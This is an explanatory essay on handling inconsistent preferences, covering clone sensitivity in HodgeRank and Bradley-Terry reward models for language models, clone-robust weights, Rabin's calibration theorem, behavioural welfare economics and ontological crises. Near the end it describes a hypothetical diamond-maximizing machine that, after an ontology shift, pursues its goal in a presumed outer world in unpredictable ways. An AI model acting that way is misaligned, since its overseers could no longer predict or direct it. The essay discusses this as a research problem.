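Listing an outcome twice can change the distances between utilities even when their order stays the same. Suppose a person ranks A above B above C, and each answer counts as a margin of 1. The utilities are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so B is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C. If C is listed twice, the utilities become 3/4, 1/4 and −1/2, although the person has said nothing new about B or about gambling. The coin toss is now worth 1/8, so B is better than the toss.

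The answer also depends on how researchers calculate the margins. If every viewer rates every film, and the margin between two films is the average difference in stars, the margins always add up, so the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C equals the margin of A over C. In the Netflix data, about 99% of the possible ratings are missing, so the averages for different pairs come from different groups of viewers. The margins then may not add up, and listing a film in two editions could change the order of other films.

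Removing an outcome has the opposite effect to copying it. If we fit utilities to A, B and C and then drop C, A leads B by 2/3, but if we drop C before fitting, A leads B by the full 3. The timing of the repair therefore matters, as it did in niplav's counterexample. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* also applies HodgeRank to preferences over lotteries, but concludes that weighted comparisons cannot represent some common inconsistencies in people's stated preferences.

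Dividing an outcome's weight among its copies works here as it does for minimal-edit repair. If C has a weight of 1/3 and its two copies get 1/6 each, A again leads B by 2/3. Here too, someone has to choose the original weights.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of reward models usually fit the Bradley-Terry model instead of using least squares. If p(x,y) is the proportion of annotators who prefer answer x to answer y, the regularized version picks the rewards r that minimize

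−Σ p(x,y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) × Σ r(x)².

The first sum is small when the rewards make the annotators' choices likely. The second keeps the rewards from growing without limit, which could otherwise happen if one answer always won. The constant λ controls how strongly it does so.

At the minimum, every answer x satisfies

Σ p(x,y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ × r(x),

where both sums run over all the answers y on the list. The left side is the answer's total win rate. The right side increases with r(x), so an answer with a higher win rate gets a higher reward. The fitted model therefore ranks answers by their average win rate against the list, much as HodgeRank ranks outcomes by their average margin. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the core of this result back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

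Near-duplicates are common in this setting because language models tend to produce a few main types of answer in many slightly different wordings. The number of wordings of each type depends on how developers sampled and filtered the answers, as well as on what people like.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding another version of an answer can change the fitted rewards. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ. The rewards of the two similar answers must also be within δ of each other.

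Their counterexample has three answers and three types of annotator. An annotator who gives two answers the values 100 and 10 in the table picks the first with odds of 100 to 10. (The rewards are the logarithms of these values.)

| Share of annotators | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Each annotator has a coherent set of rewards, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. Answer a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. The win rates add up to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c, counting a half for each answer against itself. Adding an exact copy of c to the list changes the totals to 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each version of c, so the model's highest reward moves from a to b.

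HodgeRank's formula also explains this reversal. If the margin is the win rate minus a half, b overtakes a when versions of c make up more than about 42% of the list. Adding one copy of c is enough, because it raises c's share from a third to a half.

Some developers replace the annotators' votes on each question with the majority verdict before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. This ranking still depends on which answers are listed. Here, the three answers tie with one win each, but after c is copied, b has two wins and comes first alone.

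The order would not depend on the list if all annotators had the same rewards and chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. An answer with a higher reward would then have a higher win rate against any list. When annotators differ, one might try to estimate each answer's average reward, since that doesn't depend on what else is listed. But Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover this average from the group's win rates. For example, b will beat a two-thirds of the time if everyone mildly prefers b, but also if half the annotators like b enormously more than a and the other half slightly prefer a. The average reward for b is very different in the two cases.

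Asking each person more questions can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is. A developer could then calculate average rewards directly. Other researchers are studying the fitted model without assuming that its description of annotators is correct. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the distribution of comparisons in a dataset and examines which reward the usual method learns from it.

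### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the effect on a small neural network. They used GPT-4o mini to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and to simulate the annotators. Of the simulated annotators, 40% really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were not interested in food. Another 30% ranked food first, then romance, then art, and the remaining 30% ranked art first, then food, then romance.

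Two datasets each contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions. The first covered these three topics, and the second added "restaurants" as a fourth. The four topics were equally likely, so about half the descriptions in the second dataset were about food or restaurants. The researchers trained the reward model 20 times on each dataset and averaged the results. Romance had the highest average reward with the first dataset, and art had the highest with the second.

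The simulated annotators have the same pattern of preferences as those in the proof. Romance corresponds to a, art to b and food to c, so the researchers had reason to expect this reversal. The experiment shows that the effect still occurs when a neural network learns from noisy data in which each description appears in only one comparison. It doesn't show how often duplicates change the rewards of real systems, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that a model simply asked to describe Paris might mix the topics in each answer.

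Later training can magnify such changes. In the standard method, developers adjust the language model so that the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the adjustment. If one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the adjustment multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about seven when β is 10, but by only 1.2 when β is 1.

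### Weighting answers by how much space they cover

To reduce the influence of duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues give each answer a weight. They represent answers as points in a space S of possible answers, with similar answers close together. The weight w(y) is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other answer on the list. Each comparison of x and y counts in proportion to w(x) × w(y), and each answer's part of the regularization term counts in proportion to its weight.

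For example, suppose S is a unit square with answers at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the last answer at (0.9,1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two similar answers have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the original's 0.375.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted version is robust to approximate clones if each annotator gives similar rewards to answers that are close together. It ranks answers by weighted average win rate, so the formula with shares still applies, but the shares now depend on the space instead of the number of copies. In the Paris experiment, adding the restaurant descriptions barely changed the average rewards for the three topics.

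The proof assumes enough comparisons of every pair to know the true win rates, but developers often have only one comparison for each answer. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one alternative, although the groups could also be near-duplicates of each other.

The weights also depend on the choice of S. Suppose the three answers in the proof lie along a line, with a at 0, b at 0.5 and c at 1. If S runs from 0 to 1, c gets a weight of 0.25, so a comes first. If S runs from 0 to 2, c gets 0.625, well above the 0.42 at which b overtakes a, so b comes first. The two cases have the same listed answers and the same opinions, and differ only in which unlisted answers count as possible.

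In the Paris experiment, the researchers tried two spaces. One was a cube in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. The other contained only points whose coordinates were within a factor of two of those of some observed description. Romance came first in both spaces, with and without the extra topic, but the example on the line shows that such agreement isn't guaranteed for other datasets.

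The choice of distance matters in the same way. A description of restaurants can be closer to one of food in one embedding and closer to one of nightlife in another, and the weights will differ accordingly. An embedding might also place two medical answers close together when they differ only in the word "not", although annotators would judge them very differently. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of deciding when two answers count as close.

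Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, found another problem, which is that two answers close together can have very different weights. In the square, the new answer at (0.9,1) gets a weight of 0.395, while the original at (1,1) is left with 0.025. If annotators treat the two almost alike, this hardly affects the fitted rewards. But because nearly all the original's influence has moved to the new answer, the rewards could be distorted if the new answer's data are wrong or someone has tampered with them.

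Berriaud and Wattenhofer looked for a better rule and found a conflict between reasonable requirements. Suppose a list has one isolated item and a group of three similar ones, and the isolated item and the group each get half the total weight. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one item, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. As the whole group shrinks towards a single point, the two arrangements become almost identical, but their weights stay different. The second arrangement also still gives unequal weights to items that are nearly identical.

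No rule can therefore treat symmetric items alike, give near-duplicates nearly equal weights and always preserve the total weight of a group. Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the last requirement. Their rules let a new item reduce the weight of any item within a chosen radius, while items further away keep almost all of their weight. They construct such rules for Euclidean space, but the user must supply the distance measure and the radius.

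### Returning a lottery instead of utilities

Another approach is to use a maximal lottery instead of fitting a single score. A maximal lottery is a random choice among the outcomes that does at least as well, on average, as any other random choice. In the first example, where A beats B by 3 and the other two margins are 2, it picks A with probability 2/7, B with 2/7 and C with 3/7. These are also the shares of the list that A, B and C must take up for HodgeRank to give them the same utility.

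If C is listed twice, the two copies split its probability of 3/7 in any proportion, and the probabilities of A and B don't change. Maximal lotteries are therefore unaffected by exact clones. Some developers use a method called Nash learning from human feedback to train language models towards a version of this lottery.

Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Suppose a second version of C has the same margins against A and B but beats the original C by any margin, however small. The new version then takes the whole 3/7 and the original gets nothing. Halpern and colleagues note this sensitivity to approximate clones. It does little harm in this example, because the total probability of C is unchanged and a user who can't tell the versions apart wouldn't notice. A lottery also doesn't give each outcome a utility, so it can't replace utility fitting when someone needs to know how much better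 one outcome is than another.

### When the score depends on a few features

So far, each answer has had its own reward. In practice, a reward model calculates the reward from features of the answer, so it can score answers nobody has compared. With some choices of features, the fitted reward can depend on which answers are listed, even when everyone has the same coherent ranking.

Suppose length is the only feature, so the reward is a constant θ times the number of words. Answers P, Q and R have 100, 200 and 1,100 words, and every annotator prefers R to P and P to Q. If only P and Q are on the list, the fitted θ is negative and P correctly gets the higher reward. Adding R makes θ positive, because annotators prefer a much longer answer in two comparisons and a slightly shorter one in only one. Q then gets a higher reward than P, although every annotator prefers P.

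According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind, which covers the Bradley-Terry model and many other ways of fitting rewards that are linear in the features. Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to richer models. The problem disappears when each answer can have its own reward, because the Borda order always respects a unanimous preference. A reward model can't avoid features entirely, but adding the right one can help. In the example, a second feature that measures padding might let the model reward P above Q and R above both.

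### Final wealth or gains and losses

Economists make a similar choice when they fit a utility function to people's decisions about money. They can treat the outcome of a gamble as the person's total wealth afterwards or as the amount gained or lost. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this choice matters a great deal.

Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would lose them $100 or win them $110, and would do so at any level of wealth. This seems only mildly cautious. Suppose also that their utility depends on final wealth and that each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the one before. Rabin proved that they must then turn down a coin toss that would lose them $1,000 or win them any sum, however large.

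The proof works by applying the small refusal again and again. Call the utility of the last $100 the person owns one unit.

1. The person turns down the small gamble, so the next $110 is worth at most one unit.
2. The last $100 of that $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a unit. Someone who is $110 richer also turns down the gamble, so the following $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit as well.
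3. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the limit on the one before. The total, 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …, never exceeds 11 units, however large the prize.
4. Losses grow in the opposite direction. Losing $110 costs at least 1.1 units, losing another $110 costs at least 1.21 more, and so on. Nine such losses come to $990 and cost at least 14.9 units.

The possible loss therefore outweighs any prize. Rabin showed that the refusal causes problems even if it doesn't hold at every level of wealth. Someone with $340,000 who would turn down a coin toss to lose $100 or win $105 whenever they had less than $350,000 must also turn down a coin toss to lose $4,000 or win $635,670.

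Many people would turn down the small gamble but risk $1,000 for a good chance of a fortune. A procedure that fits this kind of utility function to final wealth can't match both choices, so it has to treat one as a mistake. Rabin concluded that caution about small gambles must have another explanation, such as a special dislike of losses.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the argument is not a problem for expected utility theory as such, because the axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of final wealth. If outcomes are gains and losses, the refusals at different levels of wealth all involve the same two outcomes, a loss of $100 and a gain of $110. The refusals then imply only that u(110) + u(−100) is less than 2u(0), and the steps of Rabin's proof no longer follow from one another.

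Suppose a person values a gain at its dollar amount but counts every loss double. The small gamble is worth (110 − 200)/2 = −45, so they turn it down at any level of wealth. A coin toss to lose $1,000 or win $2,100 is worth (2,100 − 2,000)/2 = 50, so they accept it. Both choices fit the same way of valuing gains and losses, so neither needs repair.

Rabin's argument applies again if the person also prefers a sure gain of x dollars to a coin toss between x − 100 and x + 110, for every x. The refusals then involve many different gains, so its steps connect again. A researcher can therefore ask about such gambles to test whether changing the variable solves the problem. The person who counts losses double passes this test, because they take the gamble whenever x is at least 100.

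Gains and losses must be measured from a starting point. Suppose this person receives $1,000 and is then offered the small gamble. Measured from their wealth after the gift, the gamble is still worth −45, and they should turn it down. Measured from their wealth before the gift, the choice is between a sure gain of $1,000 and a coin toss between $900 and $1,110, which is worth $1,005, and they should accept. The final amounts of money are the same in both cases, and the utility function does not specify which starting point to use.

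## How do economists recover preferences from inconsistent choices, and who decides what is a frame?

Someone who dislikes losses can make different choices depending on whether they measure gains from before or after a $1,000 gift, even when the final sums are the same. An economist judging which choice is better for them could treat the starting point as part of the outcome, in which case the choices don't conflict. The economist could also treat it as a frame, a feature of how the outcomes are presented, and look for preferences that don't depend on it. Behavioural welfare economics is the study of how to judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent, and its methods differ on what belongs to the outcome and what is a frame.

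### Ranking options by what people never choose

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu and d is an "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting, such as the order of the options or the default, that may affect the choice but that a planner ignores when judging the result. Bernheim and Rangel write x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and the condition. If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, P* leaves the two unranked.

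Suppose the traveller picks Italy over France, France over Portugal and Portugal over Italy, but picks Italy when all three are available. P* then ranks Italy above France and France above Portugal. It doesn't rank Italy against Portugal, because the traveller has chosen each when the other was available. Only Italy has nothing ranked above it. Minimal-edit repair would have to overrule one of the pairwise choices, whereas under P* the conflicting evidence is inconclusive.

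P* can't contain a cycle if the person has made a choice from a menu containing all the options in it. Suppose P* ranked A over B, B over C and C over A. From a menu of all three, the person couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available, so they couldn't choose anything. But if the traveller has only ever chosen between pairs, the original cycle remains and every country has another ranked above it.

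Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* never implies that a person could have chosen a better option from the same menu, and that any other relation with this property ranks only pairs that P* also ranks.

Unlike the methods that count or average comparisons, P* doesn't change when someone splits an outcome into clones. If the traveller treats Rome and Florence exactly as they treated Italy, the new menus only repeat the old choices, so if they never chose an option over Italy, they never choose it over Rome. But a single contrary choice removes a ranking, so P* may rank very little when the record of choices is long and varied.

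### Moving a condition into the outcomes

What P* ranks depends on which conditions count as ancillary. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. With the delivery time held fixed, workers chose unhealthy snacks more often if they made the choice in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than if they made it after lunch. Suppose one worker chooses between an apple and a Mars bar in this way:

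| Time of choice | Time of delivery | Snack chosen |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | After lunch | Apple |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | Apple |
| After lunch | Late afternoon | Apple |
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | Mars bar |

If both times are ancillary, P* doesn't rank the snacks, because the worker took the Mars bar once. If the time of delivery is part of the outcome, P* ranks an apple after lunch above a Mars bar after lunch but still doesn't rank the two late-afternoon snacks. If the time of choice is also part of the outcome, every row has a clear winner, which in the last row is the Mars bar. But this is the unlimited redescription that makes every choice coherent.

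Treating a condition as part of the outcome can add rankings between options that share that condition, but it can never reverse one. If the worker never chose a Mars bar over an apple under any condition, they never did so in the late afternoon either.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating features of the outcome from ancillary conditions by imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when the planner picks it, so its colour belongs to the outcome. The same is true of the time of delivery. But a planner cannot provide "a Mars bar that the worker chose in the late afternoon", because the worker would no longer be choosing, so the time of choice is an ancillary condition.

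The test works less well when people care about the act of choosing. Sen's polite guest takes the medium slice when offered small, medium and large, but the small slice when offered only small and medium, because she doesn't want to take the largest. If the host serves her, she isn't taking anything, so the test leaves her politeness out of the outcomes. P* then doesn't rank small against medium. That may suit a host who wonders which slice she would enjoy, but it doesn't help the guest much when she chooses for herself.

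Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may disagree with them about what counts as a frame. They also let the analyst exclude some choices from the evidence, which can reverse a ranking. One analyst might exclude the worker's late-afternoon choices on the grounds that hunger weakens self-control, and the apple would then rank above the Mars bar for both delivery times. Another might exclude the choices made after lunch, on the grounds that a person who has just eaten can't appreciate how good a Mars bar will be at five o'clock. The Mars bar would then rank higher for late delivery. An analyst can't tell from the choices alone which exclusion is right.

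### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar model. A person chooses from a set of alternatives A under a frame f, which they define as observable information that affects choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. Examples are the order of candidates on a ballot and a picture of a casino table on the cover of a holiday catalogue. If a matchmaker chooses a husband from the set A for a woman f, the notation (A, f) would still fit, but f isn't a frame, because the best choice depends on who she is and a match with one woman is a different outcome from a match with another.

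Salant and Rubinstein's definition of a frame relies on a judgment about what is rational, while Bernheim and Rangel's test depends on what would change if someone else chose. The two can give different results. For example, politeness is a rational reason for a guest to leave the largest slice, so it isn't a frame under Salant and Rubinstein's definition, but it counts as one under Bernheim and Rangel's test because it no longer matters when the host chooses for the guest.

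Salant and Rubinstein study a relation that ranks x above y if the person picks x from the pair under every frame. It ignores larger menus, so it can rank pairs that P* doesn't, but it can also contain cycles. In the traveller's case it ranks Portugal above Italy, so the cycle returns. Salant and Rubinstein give conditions under which the relation is transitive. One is that each frame makes the person choose according to some ranking, as when one frame draws attention to price and another to comfort.

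Salant and Rubinstein also show how much information an economist loses by ignoring how a frame works. In one example, a person gives each option a weight, multiplies it by the option's number of advertisements, and picks the option with the highest result. Suppose Rome has a weight of 3 and Lisbon a weight of 1. The person picks Rome when the two have equal advertising, but Lisbon when it has four advertisements to Rome's one. Since the person would pick any option with enough advertising, a relation that requires agreement across all frames ranks nothing. An economist who knew the rule could still recover the weights by finding out how much advertising Lisbon needs to match Rome. Treating those weights as the person's real preferences would be a further step, and they have reservations about identifying choice with well-being at all.

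### Correcting choices for a known bias

Some economists want a definite answer where P* gives none, so they model the psychological effect that distorts a choice and then remove that effect. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, keep expected utility as the standard for good decisions but use prospect theory to describe how people answer questions about gambles. People tend to give some probabilities too much or too little weight, and to count losses more heavily than gains. The authors correct for both tendencies by working backwards from people's answers to the utilities that would have produced them.

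Take the traveller who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (utility 1) and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam (utility 0), which gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4. Suppose the traveller thinks of Bangkok as already theirs. Cardiff is then a gain and Amsterdam a loss, and if Bangkok's utility is u, indifference means that

w⁺(3/4) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1/4) × u.

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights people give to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is the extra weight they give to losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, w⁺(3/4) is about 0.568, w⁻(1/4) is about 0.294 and λ is 2.25, so u is about 0.46. If the traveller instead sees all three cities as gains compared with Amsterdam, loss aversion doesn't apply and u is 0.57. The analyst has to decide which starting point the traveller had in mind.

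Decision analysts had noticed that two standard ways of measuring utility gave systematically different results. In one, people state the probability that would make a gamble as good as a sure thing, and in the other, they state the sure thing that would be as good as a gamble. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed the difference. This is good evidence that the correction reflects something about how people answer, but two methods can agree without measuring what is good for the person.

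### What is a coffee mug worth?

The best-known case for such a correction involves no probabilities. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, divided students into groups and asked what a coffee mug was worth to them. "Sellers" received a mug and said whether they would give it up at each of a range of prices. "Choosers" said, for each of the same amounts, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Both groups could go home with a mug or with the same sums, yet the median value was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. "Buyers", who had to pay with their own money, gave a median of $2.87.

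Loss aversion accounts for the gap between sellers and choosers. Someone who values receiving a mug at m, and who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, will ask 2.25m to give it up. Dividing the sellers' $7.12 by 2.25 gives $3.16, which is almost the same as the choosers' price, so the purified value of a mug is a little over $3.

An analyst making the correction has to treat the buyers differently. If they had felt the money they spent as a loss, they should have offered only about $1.39, which is $3.12 divided by 2.25. Their actual price was close to the choosers', which suggests that people don't treat ordinary spending as a loss. An analyst who corrected the buyers' price for loss aversion anyway would multiply it by 2.25 and value the mug at $6.46.

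All these calculations assume that the only outcomes are leaving with a mug and leaving with money. If giving up a mug is a different outcome from not receiving one, the $7.12 is a price for giving up a mug and the $3.12 is a price for going without one. The two prices then don't conflict, so there is nothing to correct.

The choice of outcomes affects what a planner should do. Suppose the planner can replace a typical owner's mug with $5. At a purified value of $3.16, the owner gains from the swap. If giving up the mug is an outcome of its own, the owner needs $7.12 to break even and loses from the swap. P* ranks neither option above the other if the same person would give both answers. (Each student belonged to only one group, so the experiment doesn't show this for any individual.)

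Imagining that a planner makes the choice removes the word "sell", but it doesn't fully settle the matter, because an owner may still mind losing the mug. A researcher could check by taking mugs from some owners and later asking how much they missed them. If owners expected to miss the mugs and then didn't, that would support treating the higher price as a mistake. If they did miss them, the loss belongs in the description of the outcome.

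### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues object that purification usually has no basis for saying which of two conflicting choices is the mistake. Loss aversion explains why sellers ask for more than choosers, but not whether sellers value the mug too highly or choosers value it too little. Similarly, hunger explains why workers choose differently at different times of day, but not whether an apple or a Mars bar is the rational choice.

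They criticize Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler in particular, who argue that governments and firms should "nudge" people towards better choices by changing how options are presented. In Sunstein and Thaler's standard example, a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. Sunstein and Thaler want the director to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment. They define bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

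Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" inside each person, which has consistent preferences but is kept from acting on them by a psychological shell. Psychologists can describe the shell, but proponents of purification offer no theory of how the agent inside would form its preferences. If the customer has no settled preference between cake and fruit, removing the effect of the display doesn't reveal one.

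They accept that some mistakes are clear. Energy companies may sell the same electricity under several complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. These tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, whatever customers perceive, but mugs and snacks have no equivalent ranking.

Hausman agrees that nobody has an inner rational agent, but denies that purification needs one. He describes someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets each binge soon afterwards. It seems safe to conclude that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. This conclusion rests on her other attitudes, so we don't have to suppose that some hidden part of her has already reached it. The answer is convincing for the sugar binges, where her concern for her health and her regret both support the conclusion, but the mug experiment offers no comparable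 evidence.

A more general defence relies on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, not how they were formed. It requires, among other things, that preferences be transitive. On this account, purified preferences are the ones the person would have if they met all such requirements, so nobody needs to find a psychological process that produces them. But several sets of preferences may meet these requirements. For example, any of the three rankings would break the traveller's cycle.

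Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, develops this point into an objection. She grants that people ought to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It doesn't follow that an economist can measure the consistent preferences of someone who hasn't formed them yet. Her example is a person comparing three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
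| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who prefers whichever flat wins on more features will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E. Rationality may require them to settle on a ranking, but if they have no view about how much commuting a larger flat is worth, nothing about them determines which one. The cycle also depends on how they list the features. If they replace "commute" with the journey's length, cost and crowding, and all three favour the flat with the shorter commute, the cycle disappears, because D now beats E by three features to two, and D beats C and C beats E by four to one.

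An economist who fills such gaps may unknowingly substitute their own values. Thoma argues that discussions of nudging tend to presume that people really want the healthier option, and that corrections based on prospect theory impose a neutral attitude to risk. She says economists can avoid this by using methods that leave some welfare comparisons undecided, such as Bernheim and Rangel's. Or they can adopt a less subjective idea of welfare, such as one that favours health where people's own preferences are unsettled, as long as they do so openly and under democratic control. She thinks the choice between the two is partly moral and political.

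Thoma doesn't treat every effect of the setting as a frame. The decor of a restaurant may change the experience of a meal, and if it does, it belongs in the description of the option. This suggests a more modest kind of purification, in which a planner first asks why a person's choices vary and corrects them only if the cause justifies it. The planner could correct the choice of a customer who misread a tariff, but should leave the diner's choice alone if the decor matters to them. If a person's choices vary because they have no settled preference, there is nothing to correct.

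### Four principles that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, ask whether any general method could infer a person's true preferences from inconsistent choices. They compare what the person chooses in each context with what is better for them in that context, and identify four principles:

1. Normative individualism: x can be better than y only if the person chooses x over y in at least one context, and x must be better if they choose it in every context.
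2. Behavioural context-independence: the person makes the same choice in every context.
3. Normative context-independence: what is better for the person is the same in every context.
4. Consumer sovereignty: in each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them.

The principles are consistent with each other if behaviour doesn't depend on context. The person then always makes the same choice between x and y, so normative individualism implies that the chosen option is better in every context, as the third and fourth principles require.

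Suppose someone would keep a mug rather than sell it for $5, but would take $5 rather than receive a mug. The second principle fails. Consumer sovereignty implies that the mug is better in the selling context and the money is better in the choosing context, so the third principle fails too. If we keep the third principle instead, either the mug or the money is better in both contexts, so one of the choices is a mistake and consumer sovereignty fails. Normative individualism can't settle which option is better, because the person chooses each one in one context.

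Purification keeps the assumption that preferences should not depend on context, and gives up consumer sovereignty. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that this is hard to justify when behaviour varies, and that a general method for finding true preferences may therefore be impossible. Their argument does not rule out success in particular cases. For example, if a person regrets one of two inconsistent choices, the regret is extra evidence about which choice to overrule.

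The conflict also depends on what the theorist has already decided to count as context. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev define a context property as one that influences a person's choice but that the theorist considers irrelevant to that person's welfare. If the theorist decides that giving up a mug itself affects the person's welfare, it is no longer a context property. The two choices then concern different outcomes, and all four principles can hold.

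The 2026 paper compares the values behind several methods. Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the criticism of the inner rational agent, keeps consumer sovereignty and wants institutions to give people opportunities to choose, even when their choices are inconsistent. He would let the owner keep the mug and the chooser take the money, without trying to work out which is better. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross instead estimate people's attitudes to risk from simple laboratory choices, then use them to judge decisions about insurance or investments. Their method treats the laboratory as the setting with the fewest distractions, so the experimenter's design helps determine what counts as an error elsewhere.

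Daniel Kahneman proposed ignoring people's choices and instead adding up how good or bad they feel from moment to moment. This requires a rule for adding up the moments, which the person may not accept. They might care more about how they remember a holiday than how they felt during it, and Kahneman later gave more importance to people's satisfaction with their lives as they remember them.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep normative individualism but replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle, consumer autonomy. We can take a choice as showing what is better for a person only if they know about the features of the context that influenced it. In their example, a politician's team artificially raises his profile on social media. A voter who doesn't realize that this visibility affects their vote is not choosing autonomously. Awareness isn't enough, since a person with an addiction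 may know exactly what is influencing them and wish it weren't. The economist's task is to tell people about such influences and let them compare the views they hold in different contexts. The economist would still have to decide which influences to mention.

### What behaviour alone can't show

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that no record of behaviour is enough to separate a person's preferences from their errors without further assumptions. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes any biases. The agent's behaviour in every situation it could face is p(R), and the problem is to infer R from that behaviour alone.

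Any reward function fits any behaviour, because p could be a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. Take the gambling addict who loses money at the casino. At least four explanations fit everything he does:

- He wants money and makes mistakes when he gambles.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and does it perfectly.
- He wants the exact opposite, and always picks the worst option by his own standards.
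- He wants nothing and acts out of habit.

More observations don't help, because the four explanations also agree about every situation that nobody has observed.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They proved that the last three explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. This is because running any program that contains a planner and a reward can produce the behaviour, and a few more lines can turn that behaviour into "he wants to do exactly this". The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

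The theorem limits what we can learn from regret. When the addict says he wishes he had stayed at home, his statement is also behaviour, and it is consistent with all four explanations. His regret is evidence that he wants to keep his money only if we assume that what he says afterwards reflects his wishes better than his bets do. That assumption is reasonable in his case, but we can't prove it from his behaviour.

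Even knowing what someone prefers at each moment may not reveal whether they are inconsistent. The essay *Do I contradict myself?* describes a person whose favourite film depends on their mood. They would like more control over their moods but don't want to lose them, so a procedure that gave them one permanent favourite would remove something they value. Another person with the same changing favourites might find the changes a nuisance and welcome the repair.

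## What becomes of preferences when the agent's model of the world changes?

Someone who divides Italy into Rome and Florence still believes Italy exists, but other changes to a person's model of the world remove the thing they cared about. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of someone who values the continuation of their own life and then reads Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Thought experiments about teleportation, and about people who split in two or merge into one, make it hard to believe in a single fixed self. The reader will probably still care about survival and try to attach that concern to a new idea of what a person is.

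niplav separates three terms that writers on this subject often mix. Ontology identification means finding the things a goal refers to within a model of the world. An ontological shift occurs when the model changes but the terms of the goal don't. An ontological crisis is the result, and the agent's behaviour may then be undefined.

An agent can keep acting through a crisis. The Arbital entry *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical machine designed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they build the machine to consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. The machine then observes nuclear and quantum effects. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating those effects. It will therefore try to make diamonds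 in the world outside the supposed simulation, and its behavior in our world is hard to predict.

### Matching two models by how they behave

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs a new way to evaluate its situation.

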